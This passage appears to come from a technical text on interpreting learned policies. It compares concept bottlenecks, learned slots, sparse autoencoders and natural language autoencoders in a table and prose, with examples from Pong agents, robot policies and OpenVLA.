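| Question | Concept bottleneck | Learned clusters or slots | Sparse autoencoder | Natural language autoencoder |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What labels does it need? | Values for every concept during training | None for training | None to find features, but some to name and test them | None for each activation, but written summaries for the warm start |
| Can it find features nobody foresaw? | No | Yes, but without reliable names | Yes, if somebody can interpret them | Yes, along with many false claims |
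| Must the decision pass through the features? | Yes, unless there is a side channel | Yes | No | No |
| What does it do to performance? | Little with a good vocabulary, much with a poor one | No measurable loss in Go, complete failure in Breakout | Leaves the network unchanged | Leaves the network unchanged |

Naming features after training saves fewer labels than it seems to. Ahmed and colleagues needed the true concepts for every frame they used to choose or test names, much as a concept bottleneck needs them for training. With those labels, a linear probe could read every concept on the real robot, while the sparse autoencoder yielded valid names for only some. Waiting does have an advantage, because the policy no longer changes and the labels do not become outdated as they do when a policy is still learning.

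The main benefit of naming features after training is finding ones that nobody listed, but only some naming methods allow this. The rule for robot policies can only choose from its list, so it leaves a feature unnamed if no listed concept fits. Open-ended methods, in which a person or a language model proposes the name, revealed the feature for testing a rule and the cause of the Russian answers, but in both cases somebody had to check the interpretation against other evidence.

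A concept bottleneck without a side channel is better when someone needs to know that a policy does not use certain information. Deleting the opponent from the Pong agents' list of objects removed it from their decisions, because their object extractor did not learn from the reward. Switching off an "opponent" feature in a sparse autoencoder would not guarantee this, since other features, or the part of the activations that the autoencoder fails to reconstruct, could still carry the opponent's position. For OpenVLA's spatial tasks, the unreconstructed part was about a fifth of the variance.

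Naming features after training doesn't reduce performance, because the policy still uses its full activation, including everything the named features leave out. If a designer made the policy decide using only the activation reconstructed from the named features, it would lose that remaining information and might perform worse.
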